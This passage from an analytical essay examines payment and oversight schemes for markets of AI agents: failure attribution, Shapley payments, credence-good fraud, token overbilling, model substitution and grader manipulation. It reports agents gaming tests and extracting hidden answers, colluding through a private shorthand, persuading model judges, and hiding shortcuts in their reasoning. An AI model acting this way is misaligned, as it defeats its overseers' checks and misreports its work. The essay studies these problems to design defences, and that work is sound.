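| Method of Wang and colleagues | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Jev alone, reading the whole log | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| BLADE | 54.0% | 31.0% |

The first four rows come from Jin and colleagues and the last two from Guo and colleagues. The two studies used different models, so small differences between their results mean little. Much of BLADE's score on the program-assembled teams comes from Jev itself.

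Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step. BLADE identified the correct agent in 66.7% of the program-assembled runs and 58.6% of the hand-designed ones, which may already be accurate enough to be useful. Suppose all three agents in the report example need the analyst's stake of $0.375. If the principal fines whichever agent the method identifies, and the method is right two-thirds of the time, the fine has to be $0.375 / 0.667 = $0.56. Careful agents still produce one wrong report in ten, so together they pay about $0.06 per report in fines. Fining all three $0.375 for every failure requires no tracing and costs them about $0.11 per report. Tracing therefore halves what careful agents pay in fines, whereas blaming an agent at random would not reduce it.

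BLADE's handoff checks resemble the comparisons in a chain of claims. In one failed run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart, and the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A claim against the supplier should fail because its work was correct. But a faulty handoff is weak evidence of what caused the overall failure. On Who&When, only 11.9% of the decisions that BLADE flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step. Some of the others may have been real errors that a later agent corrected or that made no difference. If every flag led to a claim for the lost $1.00, most claims would be against the wrong step.

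The benchmark also obscures mixed causes, because it counts only the earliest decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in which agents keep repeating the same unsuccessful attempt. Its method attributes the failure to the step that starts or sustains the loop, though several agents may have had a chance to end it. In another benchmark, Aegis, several agents can be at fault in one conversation. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that GPT-4.1, now an old model, named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of 600 conversations.

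Some methods have scored much higher, but on artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) built 12,326 failed runs by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. ReCast, trained on runs of the same kind, found the inserted step in 91.4% of the held-out text runs. BLADE found it in 80.9% of the runs that used Magentic-One.

Xu and Gao give reasons to discount such figures. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-counting classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors by looking at each step's reasoning in isolation. It couldn't have compared a claim with its source, so it must have relied on the style of the inserted errors. In one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when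 plausible reasoning was added to the later steps. Untrained models lost at most 9 points. Before testing BLADE, Guo and colleagues removed a similar giveaway, a record that identified the inserted step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs.

Natural failures look different from inserted errors. On a third benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall, but the classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. An owner that plants defects in its pipeline to train a claims judge may therefore get a judge that recognises mainly planted defects. Agents in a market can also gain by writing logs that shift the blame, a difficulty these benchmarks leave out.

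For now, automatic tracing is probably best used to decide which steps to examine. It is cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE cost about $1.90 for 1,228 runs, or less than a fifth of a cent each. On one set of runs from TraceElephant, another benchmark, ReCast ranked the right step first 36% of the time but placed it among its top five 78% of the time. A more expensive judge could then examine those five. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that can run code and tests while investigating why a software agent failed. The best, based on GPT-5.2 Codex, reached an agreement score of 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Human annotators scored 0.93 with each other. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task, an error that would benefit careless agents.

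### Rerunning the work with one agent replaced

A single owner can also measure an agent's contribution directly by replacing that agent with a standard version, rerunning the rest of the chain and comparing the results. Under a difference payment, each agent receives the value of the actual result minus the value of the result without that agent.

Suppose the owner keeps a basic "stock" version of each agent, and the stock analyst is the careless one. The original chain produces reports worth $0.90 on average. That value falls by $0.30 to $0.60 with a stock retriever, by $0.40 to $0.50 with a stock analyst, and by $0.10 to $0.80 with a stock writer. An analyst that became as careless as the stock version would lose $0.40 to save $0.15, so it has good reason to be careful. Each agent gains the full value of any improvement it makes, as Holmström's result requires.

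The payments therefore don't balance. They total $0.80, but if a chain of three stock agents produces $0.20, the original agents together add only $0.70. Because the retriever and the analyst depend on each other, the payments count the value they create jointly twice. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, which set each winner's payment by its effect on the other participants, have the same weakness. Bhatt and colleagues note that such auctions may need a subsidy and are open to collusion.

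The Shapley value divides the $0.70 exactly. It starts from the stock chain, adds the original agents one at a time, and averages each agent's contribution over every possible order. Suppose the chain produces $0.40 when only the retriever is original, $0.50 when only the analyst is, and $0.30 when only the writer is. The analyst adds $0.30 when it comes first (two of the six orders) or follows only the writer (one order), and $0.40 when it follows only the retriever (one order) or comes last (two orders), so its average is $0.35. The same calculation gives the retriever $0.25 and the writer $0.10.

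Balancing the budget weakens incentives again. Suppose an extra check costs the analyst $0.05 and raises the chance of a correct report from 90% to 96%, but only when neither of the other two agents has been replaced. The check adds $0.06 of value. A difference payment gives the analyst the full $0.06. The Shapley value gives it only $0.02, less than the check costs, because the analyst comes last in a third of the orders.

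Reruns are expensive for a $1.00 report. Replacing the writer requires repeating only the last step, but replacing the retriever requires repeating everything. If the stock retriever and writer cost as much as the originals, the three difference payments require $0.65 of extra work per report, and the Shapley value requires $1.10. Both exceed the surplus of $0.50. With ten agents, the difference payments would require 10 reruns and an exact Shapley value would require 1,023, although an owner can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders. Someone must also judge every additional report.

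The owner can save money by rerunning only one report in twenty and basing pay on averages, but the averages take many reports to become reliable because each report is either right or wrong, and chance affects both the original and the rerun. Measuring the analyst's $0.40 to within about $0.10 takes roughly 140 comparisons, or 2,800 reports at one rerun in twenty. Some work, such as sending an email to a source, can't be repeated.

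Agents can also raise their measured contribution by making themselves hard to replace. Suppose the retriever and the analyst adopt a private shorthand that no stock agent can read or write. Their reports are no better, but replacing either agent now makes the reports worthless.

| Agent | Difference payment | With shorthand | Shapley value | With shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | $0.30 | $0.90 | $0.25 | $0.32 |
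| Analyst | $0.40 | $0.90 | $0.35 | $0.32 |
| Writer | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.07 |
| Total | $0.80 | $1.90 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

The last column is rounded. Under difference payments, the pair more than doubles its income. Under the Shapley value, it gains about three cents at the writer's expense, and the analyst would want compensation for agreeing. An analyst acting alone can get a similar effect by keeping notes from earlier jobs in a private memory, so that any replacement starts without them. The owner can respond by requiring a common format for every handoff, storing notes where all agents can read them, and regularly testing whether stock agents can take over.

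The opposite problem arises when agents duplicate each other's work. If two careful analysts do the same job and the writer needs only one good analysis, removing either changes little, so difference payments give both almost nothing. The Shapley value gives each part of the credit because it also counts the cases in which the other is absent.

Agents that recognise a rerun can distort it too. A writer trying to help the analyst could do poor work whenever it sees a stock analysis in place of the analyst's own, which would make the analyst look more valuable. Reruns should therefore look like ordinary jobs and pay the same. Even then, they measure only what the checker accepts, so a difference payment can reward work that is polished but careless.

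## Sellers who know better than buyers what was needed

An analyst that has read the sources knows how carefully it worked and how much work the question needed. The writer and the principal may never learn either, which makes the analysis a credence good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, thinking of services whose buyers rely on the seller for both diagnosis and treatment. Car repair is a standard example, because most owners can't tell whether the old part had to be replaced.

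In the report example, suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and the analyst can tell which is which from a glance at the sources. Quick analysis (the careless work of earlier sections) costs $0.05 and succeeds on every easy question but no hard ones. Deep analysis costs $0.20 and succeeds on every easy question and 80% of hard ones. The overall success rates are the same as before, 50% for quick work and 90% for deep work. But the analyst can now do quick work on easy questions and deep work on hard ones. This still gets 90% right, at an average cost of $0.125, and raises the expected surplus from $0.50 to $0.575. To get the extra $0.075, the principal has to trust the analyst's word about which questions are hard.

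### Three kinds of fraud

A seller in this position can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment is doing too little. The analyst gives a hard question a quick analysis, or spot-checks two quotations and sells this as a full check.
- Overtreatment is doing more than the job needs. The analyst gives an easy question a deep analysis, or calls a model five more times to confirm what the first call established. The report is correct, but it cost $0.15 more than necessary.
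- Overcharging is billing for work that the seller didn't do. The analyst answers an easy question with quick analysis and bills for deep analysis, or runs a cheap model and bills for an expensive one.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how commercial AI services could overcharge customers who see only the final output. A provider could split a task into needlessly small parts, let its agents exchange redundant messages, report calls that it never made, or quietly switch to a cheaper model or tool. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how often providers do these things.

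An agent that uses a cheap model and bills for an expensive one is merely overcharging if the cheap model was good enough for the job. If the question was too hard for the cheap model, the agent is also undertreating, and the principal loses money and doesn't get a usable report. Overcharging by itself destroys no value. In an internal market it moves credits between agents with the same owner, but it distorts the balances the owner may use to decide which agents to keep.

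### What liability and verifiability should fix

Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out the standard theory of these markets in 2006. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests language models in a market based on this theory, as do Erlei and Meub, whose work on dishonest sellers came up earlier. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and doesn't know which it has. A solution is worth 10 to the buyer. The big treatment costs the seller 6 and solves both problems, while the small treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and a buyer that stays out of the market gets 1.6.

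Without any rules, a seller earns most by giving every buyer the small treatment and charging for the big one. This solves a buyer's problem half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so buyers who expect it enter only if the big treatment's price is 3 or less. Competition brings the price down to 3, and every big problem goes unsolved.

Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem, which rules out undertreatment. Sellers still charge everyone for the big treatment, but they use the small one wherever it works because it costs them less. Buyers expect to be overcharged, and competition lowers the price of the big treatment to 5. The theory therefore predicts no loss of value.

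Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment it received, so the seller can charge only for that one. The seller can still choose the wrong treatment, and it will favour whichever has the larger profit margin. But buyers can work out which one that is from the posted prices. They should prefer a seller that charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one, because it earns 1 either way and so gains nothing from a false diagnosis.

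| Rule | Frauds still possible | Predicted result | Total income of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Big problems go unsolved | 12 |
| Liability | Overtreatment, overcharging | Right treatment, but everyone pays the big price | 24 |
| Verifiability | Undertreatment, overtreatment | Equal margins and the right treatment | 24 |

The analyst could be made liable by having to give a refund for a wrong report. Skimping on a hard question saves the analyst $0.15 and lowers the chance of success by 80 percentage points, so a refund of about $0.19 is enough to deter it. This assumes that every wrong report is detected, which is true in the standard model but not always in practice.

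### Equal margins in the report example

The table shows what the analyst would sell under three ways of setting prices, if the principal can verify which kind of analysis it received.

| Pricing rule | Price of quick / deep | Margin on quick / deep | What the analyst sells | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for both | $0.20 / $0.20 | $0.15 / $0 | Always quick | $0.25 |
| Cost plus 20% | $0.06 / $0.24 | $0.01 / $0.04 | Always deep | $0.50 |
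| Cost plus $0.02 | $0.07 / $0.22 | $0.02 / $0.02 | What the question needs | $0.575 |

A price per token works much like cost plus 20%, which is why it encourages waste.

A change in costs can easily make the margins unequal. If a long source raises the cost of deep analysis to $0.25, the analyst loses $0.03 by doing it at the posted price and makes $0.02 by calling the question easy. An owner that records computing costs can avoid this by paying the actual cost plus a fixed $0.02, but the analyst then has no reason to save tokens. Even when the margins per job are equal, an agent that handles one job at a time earns four times as much per hour from quick work if deep analysis takes four times as long. An owner that keeps the agents with the fastest-growing balances would then select for undertreatment.

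The theory also assumes that a seller that gains nothing by lying will tell the truth.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

Erlei's first experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all eight roles in a market that met only once. It varied the rule (none, verifiability or liability) and the goal in the sellers' prompt (none stated, their own income, fairness towards the buyer, or the total payoff of both sides). It ran 40 simulated markets for each of the twelve combinations.

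With liability, every buyer entered. Without it, no buyer bought anything in any market, whatever the sellers' goal, both under verifiability and with no rules at all. Sellers asked for too much, often close to the 8 that a monopolist would charge under liability, and buyers expected them to cheat. Sellers that pursued their own income did always plan to undertreat and overcharge when no rule stopped them. Sellers with either of the other-regarding goals mostly planned honest treatment, but buyers couldn't see those goals and avoided these sellers too.

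Even under liability, the wording of the goal mattered. Sellers that were told to maximise the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging doesn't change the total. Those told to care about fairness charged the honest price 98% of the time.

People did better in the same one-off market. About two-thirds of human buyers entered when the market had no rules or had verifiability, and around 80% entered when it had liability. Only 15–20% of human sellers chose to overcharge.

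Equal margins did not prevent cheating in one version of a further test, in which human buyers faced Claude sellers. Claude saw 300 examples from the human market and copied the human habit of setting equal margins, with prices of 4 and 8. Under verifiability, 67% of buyers entered, about as many as with human sellers. Claude's prompt told it to maximise its income, and it gave every buyer the small treatment even though it earned no more by doing so. The equal margins, which were supposed to signal honesty, attracted more buyers to a seller that cheated.

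Erlei had more success with disclosure. Human sellers could delegate their decisions to a model and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, these markets outperformed all-human ones and were very efficient even without rules. The gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. An internal market's owner writes the prompts and could show them to buyers, but a prompt is a poor guide to how an agent will behave if it was trained or selected for its earnings.

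### What repeated trade changes

Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1, a newer model, and ran 50 one-off markets for each combination of rule and goal. Under liability, every buyer again took part. Without rules, buyers stayed out unless sellers were pursuing the total payoff. Those sellers lost money, but they charged so little that almost everyone bought.

The results under verifiability suggest that buyers responded more to price levels than to margins. Sellers that pursued their own income posted average prices of 5 and 9, a margin of 3 on each treatment. Nobody entered, although with honest treatment a buyer would have kept 3 on average, compared with 1.6 for staying out. Staying out was still the right decision, because these sellers planned to undertreat anyway. Sellers with no stated goal posted 4 and 7, which made the small treatment more profitable. Everyone entered that market, which was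 a mistake, since a buyer that recognized the incentive to undertreat would have expected to keep only 1.

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination. Prices fell over the first few rounds and most buyers entered the market. The table covers markets in which buyers couldn't recognise individual sellers. A later section discusses reputation, which had small and inconsistent effects here. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved, so it is zero when everyone stays out.

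| Sellers' goal | Buyers who traded | Big problems undertreated | Efficiency | Buyers who traded (verifiability) | Big problems undertreated (verifiability) | Efficiency (verifiability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 77% | 100% | 47% | 99% | 100% | 9% |
| Own income | 67% | 100% | 50% | 89% | 97% | 20% |
| Fairness | 100% | 2% | 89% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Total payoff | 100% | 6% | 87% | 100% | 3% | 95% |

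Repeated trade thus fixed the breakdown that Erlei had found, but it did not stop the cheating. Buyers kept returning to sellers that undertreated almost every big problem, as long as the price was low. An owner that looked only at trade volume would think such a market was working well.

Erlei and Meub also conclude that verifiability often makes these markets less efficient, but their efficiency figures are weak evidence for this. When sellers undertreat every big problem, treating a small problem creates a gain of 8 and treating a big one wastes 2. If half of the problems are small, the average gain is 3 per buyer, and efficiency cannot exceed 32% even if everyone trades. The reported 47% and 50% are above that limit, so buyers in those runs probably had unusually many small problems. The undertreatment rates don't depend on how many problems were small, and they show that verifiability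 failed to make the sellers honest. In a 2011 laboratory experiment with people under nearly the same rules, verifiability reduced undertreatment from 73% to 53%.

Trade between models was also more concentrated. With no stated goal and no rules, sellers with any customers served an average of three of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets. An internal market may therefore have few active sellers if its buyers all choose the lowest price.

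In both experiments, the sellers picked a treatment from a menu instead of doing real work, and everyone knew the exact costs and values. A writer that buys an analysis has far less information than these buyers had.

### Bills that buyers cannot check

In an open market, a provider can overcharge by misreporting how many tokens it used. Providers usually charge per token, and the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, which the provider reports as four. The customer sees the same word and pays twice as much. Competition can make the problem worse, because a dishonest provider that advertised half the usual price per token would win an auction that ranked bids by that price, and could then report twice as many tokens.

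Requiring providers to disclose the probability of each token would expose implausible divisions of the text. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is computationally intractable in general, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. Using a simple shortcut on a small Llama model, the researchers overstated token counts by between 0.3% and 11%, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed.

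They recommend charging per character. If every character costs the same, this is the only way of adding up prices that leaves a provider nothing to gain from misreporting tokens. It doesn't prevent overtreatment, because the provider can still earn more by writing more. It also can't be applied to text the customer never sees.

Much of what customers pay for is hidden in this way. Reasoning models generate long working notes before they answer, and many providers show only a summary. These hidden tokens "are billed as output tokens", according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). Sun and colleagues measured between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for each answer token in four OpenAI models. *CoIn* (2025) proposes having a trusted third party verify the counts. However, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues,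 2026) found that inflated counts could pass CoIn and two other recent audits, because each relied on evidence supplied by the provider.

### Cheap models sold as expensive ones

These papers on tokens show what a provider could do without being caught. There is also evidence that providers actually practice model substitution, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines as covertly using a different model from the one advertised and billed.

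*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models sold by each of three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It compared their answers with "fingerprints", the typical response patterns of known models, and 11 of the 24 offerings failed. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled test, the fingerprint method wrongly flagged 3% of honest offerings and missed 5% of substitutions, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures. However, a match with another model does not prove substitution, and three unofficial resellers are weak evidence about established providers.

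Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an offering's price and how far its accuracy fell short of the official version's, but 24 cases are too few to rule one out.

Substitution can also be hard to notice in use. One service claimed to sell GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched those of Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score almost the same on a test of graduate-level science questions, 44.6% and 42.9%, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. A buyer that tried the service only on science questions like these would have been satisfied.

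Newer tests are cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to make trivial choices, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so a statistical test can compare the answers with those from a trusted source. The method detected most substitutions among 16 recent models with 250 requests per audit, at an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048. At the upper end, an audit costs as much as one quick analysis, so it makes sense to audit a supplier occasionally but not for every report.

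Miao and colleagues also describe the test's limits. A changed system prompt can trigger an alarm even when the model is genuine. A reseller that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. When the answers differ, the test alone cannot show why.

Customers can also get the right model and still receive poor answers. All three resellers in the study by Zhang and colleagues passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning budget to save money, which would be undertreatment.

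### What an owner's logs can settle

The owner of an internal market can avoid most of these problems because its logs record which model ran, how many tokens it used and which tools it called. Verifying what a seller supplied is often expensive in human markets, but these logs make it almost free. If an analyst bills for an expensive model and the log shows a cheap one, the owner can reject the bill automatically. The owner can also attach the record to the analysis, so that the writer sees what it is buying.

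This holds fully only if the owner runs the models itself. If it rents them, its log records the model it requested and the token count the provider reported, so the owner is in the same position as any other customer.

Even a perfect log cannot show whether the work was needed. It may record that the analyst called a model twelve times, but not that three calls would have been enough. It is also hard to say how many tokens a question should take, because the same model may use very different amounts on the same prompt. Sun and colleagues used simple neural networks to predict the number of reasoning tokens in DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the predictions came within 25% of the true figure only 20–29% of the time. An owner that fined unusually long jobs would often punish agents for hard questions and push them towards undertreatment.

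Need is easier to judge across many jobs than on a single one. Suppose the principal takes five jobs that the analyst sold as deep and repeats them with quick analysis. If the analyst is honest, all five questions were hard and all five quick versions fail. If it sells deep analysis for everything, each quick version has a 50% chance of success, and all five fail only 3% of the time. The five reruns cost $0.75, including the writer's work. Undertreatment is cheaper to detect, because reports on questions that the analyst called easy should always be correct. Real questions don't divide neatly into easy and hard, so an owner would have to compare the analyst with others on similar questions. The owner would also have to recognise a correct report.

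Another option is for one agent to read the sources for a fixed fee and diagnose what kind of analysis the question needs, and for a different agent to carry it out. The first agent would gain nothing by exaggerating or understating the difficulty, but it would also gain nothing by being right. Claude's behaviour under equal margins suggests that such an agent may still choose badly. A fee of $0.02 would use up about a quarter of the $0.075 that a correct diagnosis is worth.

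## Judging delivered work and settling payment

An owner's logs can show which model an analyst ran and how many calls it made, but not whether its report is correct. The principal wants a correct report, so the market needs a judgment of the work before it releases payment. That judgment could come from the agent that bought the work, another model, a test suite or a panel of reviewers. The market can also hold payment until events show whether the report was right. The table gives the main way to distort each signal.

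| Signal that releases payment | Who can distort it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's opinion | The buyer | Finds fault with good work in order to pay less |
| A third-party model's verdict | The seller | Adds length, confidence or persuasive wording |
| Automated tests | The seller | Satisfies the tests without doing the task |
| Agreement among reviewers | The reviewers | All give the answer that takes the least effort |
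| The eventual outcome | Whoever decides if the work gets used | Rejects doubtful work, so that no outcome ever appears |

### Leaving payment to the buyer

The buyer has to read the work anyway, so collecting its opinion takes little extra effort. But the buyer keeps whatever it doesn't pay, so it has an incentive to underrate the work.

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, built a market called Diagon with 25 agents, five from each of five model families. Each agent starts with $1. In every round, each agent receives two tasks and has to hire another agent for both. Bidders submit a sealed price and a short proposal. The buyer picks a winner based on price, reputation and approach, and the winner chooses which model to use and how much reasoning effort to pay for. The buyer then inspects the result and pays between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. That percentage goes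 on both agents' records, so later partners can see which buyers underpay and which sellers disappoint. Every six rounds, the poorest agent leaves the market and the richest produces a copy, which inherits its model and skills but not its reputation.

The 234 tasks came from three existing benchmarks and included professional assignments, data queries and function calls. Liu and colleagues could therefore score the results themselves and compare the scores with what buyers chose to pay.

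Agents that traded ended up with 3.2 times the wealth of agents that did all their own tasks, and the average quality of the work was 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.46. The two systems differed in how they assigned tasks, how they settled payment and whether agents had reputations, so it's unclear from the comparison which of these mattered. The gain also depended on large tasks. Liu and colleagues multiplied every task's reward and execution cost by ten to represent bundles of work. When they removed the multiplier, the surplus no longer covered the cost of deciding what to bid and whom to hire, and the market collapsed.

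Buyers could tell excellent work from obvious failures, but for work that scored between 0 and 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. In that range, differences in quality explained less than 3% of the variation in pay. About 42% of transactions ended in a dispute, and the rate of unjustified disputes did not fall over 24 rounds, even though underpayment showed on the buyer's record. These results don't prove that buyers were cheating, because a buyer that can't judge middling work will underpay some of it by mistake.

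Sellers can make up for occasional underpayment by bidding higher. For example, if a careful analyst received only half the price for one in five of its good reports, its average income would drop by 10%, and raising its bid from $0.28 to $0.31 would offset the loss.

The guaranteed half is a bigger problem in the report example. It protects sellers from buyers that would refuse to pay anything, but it also limits the stake to half the price. Even with a perfect checker, a careful analyst needs a stake of $0.375, so the price would have to be $0.75. The analyst would then collect $0.71 on average. After covering the retriever's and the writer's costs, the principal would lose about a cent per report.

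Liu and colleagues also varied the rules one at a time. When agents could see which model family others belonged to, the share of trades between different families fell from 86% to 67%. Trading had been roughly random while families were hidden, since a buyer choosing at random among the other 24 agents would pick another family 83% of the time. Once agents could see families, they favoured their own, and the market lost some of the benefit of specialisation.

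Faster replacement did more general damage, worsening every measure tested. In this variation, the three poorest agents were replaced every three rounds. Liu and colleagues call this triple the selection pressure, but it means six times as many replacements per round, or about 24 over a full run with 25 agents. One likely reason for the damage is that newcomers have no record, so buyers and sellers kept losing the information they had built up about each other.

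Telling agents to be honest also increased disputes, because honest verdicts on poor work led to arguments. Each of these variations ran only once, so the details may not replicate. Still, the results are a reason for an owner to test rules that sound obviously helpful before adopting them.

### Models as third-party judges

A separate model that judges the work doesn't keep the money it withholds, so it lacks the buyer's motive to underpay, but it can still reward the wrong things. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes model judges that favour recognisable names and majority opinions, give too much weight to irrelevant details, and replace the stated criteria with their own interpretations. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) lists answer length as another feature that can sway them.

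A seller can exploit such preferences deliberately. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven kinds of persuasive language on model judges by adding it to flawed solutions without changing their content. The judges often gave these solutions higher scores, and every judge model in the study was vulnerable. When judges compared two solutions, persuasive wording could still reverse a correct ranking. Combining several techniques made the effect stronger.

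Judges can also be too generous when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded legal exam papers written by other models. Although it had the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis, it gave every paper a higher score than the human committee had, and it barely distinguished much better papers from much worse ones. It roughly agreed with the committee about style and use of language, but it overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had found. This was a small test of a model that is now old, but if agents were paid according to such judgments, they would gain more from polishing their work than from getting the substance right.

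Using a small judge to save money carries a further risk. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores could distinguish models made to answer questions honestly from models made to answer deceptively. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the scores were worse than random guessing. With such a judge, a higher stake could reward carelessness.

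An owner can remove some misleading cues by converting all deliveries to one format and hiding who made them. Confident wording is harder to remove because a report needs to state how certain its findings are.

### Agents that satisfy the tests

The tone of delivered work doesn't affect whether it passes a test. In the report example, a program could check that each quotation appears in its source and that repeating each calculation gives the same result, but it would not detect a missing document. An agent paid for passing has a reason to learn what the tests don't check.

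*SpecBench* (2026) measures this by giving coding agents 30 large tasks, from data-format readers to operating system kernels. Each task has a validation set of tests, which the agents work towards, and a held-out set, which checks whether the features work together in realistic use. The benchmark measures gaming as the gap between the two scores, so a program that passes all of the validation tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 40 points. Some of that gap may not come from gaming, since an honest programmer can also write code that works in the cases they tried and fails in others.

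For smaller programs, a second, held-out set of tests may add little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems that they could easily cheat on, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated explicitly, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved. A model that read the code was highly effective at catching unambiguous cases, while held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Model judges therefore look more useful for spotting blatant cheating than for grading the substance of an argument.

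Cheating can greatly change an agent's measured ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests or answers instead of solving the task.

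The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. But a market that paid automatically for passing tests would count cheating as success. The buyer would pay for work at the level of the bottom row and might receive something closer to the top row.

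METR could read the model's raw reasoning, and an owner running its own agents usually can too. This evidence is fragile because training on the reasoning would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions, which is why METR approves of OpenAI's policy against it. An internal market could apply the same pressure by accident if a checker fined agents for what their reasoning revealed and the owner then trained them on their earnings. The agents that hid their shortcuts best would do well, and a drop in detected cases would be hard to interpret, as METR warns about future models in general.

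### Waiting for the outcome

Some reports eventually prove right or wrong. If a report recommends a supplier, the principal will learn whether the supplier delivers on time. Persuasive wording can't change that, so the outcome seems a natural basis for payment.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains why judgements often can't be tested against an objective outcome. There may be no such outcome, only the product's owner may know it, or it may come too late to motivate anyone. The outcome may also depend on the judgement it is supposed to test. For example, if a member of an admissions committee can veto a candidate, a negative rating from that member ensures the candidate is rejected, so the rating and the outcome agree.

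A checker in an internal market has the same power. Suppose it loses $0.50 whenever a report it accepted turns out to be wrong. Nobody uses the reports it rejects, so nobody finds out which were right. Its safest policy is therefore to reject everything. The owner can weaken this incentive by using a small random sample of rejected reports anyway, or by having someone else examine them.

Outcomes also include luck, so a single success says little about how the analyst worked.

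### Why a checker may not check

Checking takes effort, and a checker that accepts everything unread looks much like one that read everything and found no faults. If the market pays for each fault found, checking is profitable only when

fault rate × reward for a found fault > cost of checking.

This assumes that a check always finds the fault. Careful analysts get 10% of reports wrong, so if a check costs $0.03, the reward for finding a fault must exceed $0.30 to cover the cost of checking. If a check finds only half of the faults, the reward must exceed $0.60.

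Better work weakens the incentive to check, so the required reward rises as the fault rate falls. At a fault rate of 2%, the reward is $1.50, already more than the report is worth, and at 1% it is $3.00.

With a reward of only $0.10, checking pays only if more than 30% of reports are wrong. If all analysts are careful, the checker stops reading, and some analysts notice that they no longer lose money by being careless. If all are careless, the checker reads everything, and being careful becomes worthwhile again, provided the stake is large enough. The market can settle between these extremes, with half of the analyses careless. A reward above $0.30 avoids this because it keeps the checker reading even when every analyst is careful.

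A generous reward creates the opposite temptation. If nobody verifies the alarms, a checker that rejects every report unread collects $0.30 on the 10% that really are wrong, and on the other 90% too. If the market pays only for real faults, the lazy checker still makes $0.03 per report, the same as a diligent one makes before the cost of its work. A penalty of more than about $0.033 for each false alarm would wipe out that profit. Somebody then has to decide which alarms are false, and that somebody needs an incentive too. Miller and colleagues make this objection to systems in which people rate other people's ratings, because it moves the problem up one level without solving it. (The checker and the analyst might also collude, a possibility that the next section takes up.)

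### Planted faults

The owner can avoid this regress for some reports by planting faults in them. It might change a date or swap two figures in a random sample of reports before they reach the checker. It then knows what the checker should find, without needing a more expert judge.

If the owner plants a fault in 10% of reports, about 19% contain at least one fault, and the smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile falls from $0.30 to $0.16. Planted faults also let the owner fine a checker who misses one. If 5% of reports contain a planted fault, checking is worthwhile when the reward and fine total more than $0.60, even if analysts never make a mistake. For example, the reward could be $0.20 and the fine $0.45, as long as the checker has enough credits to pay the fine.

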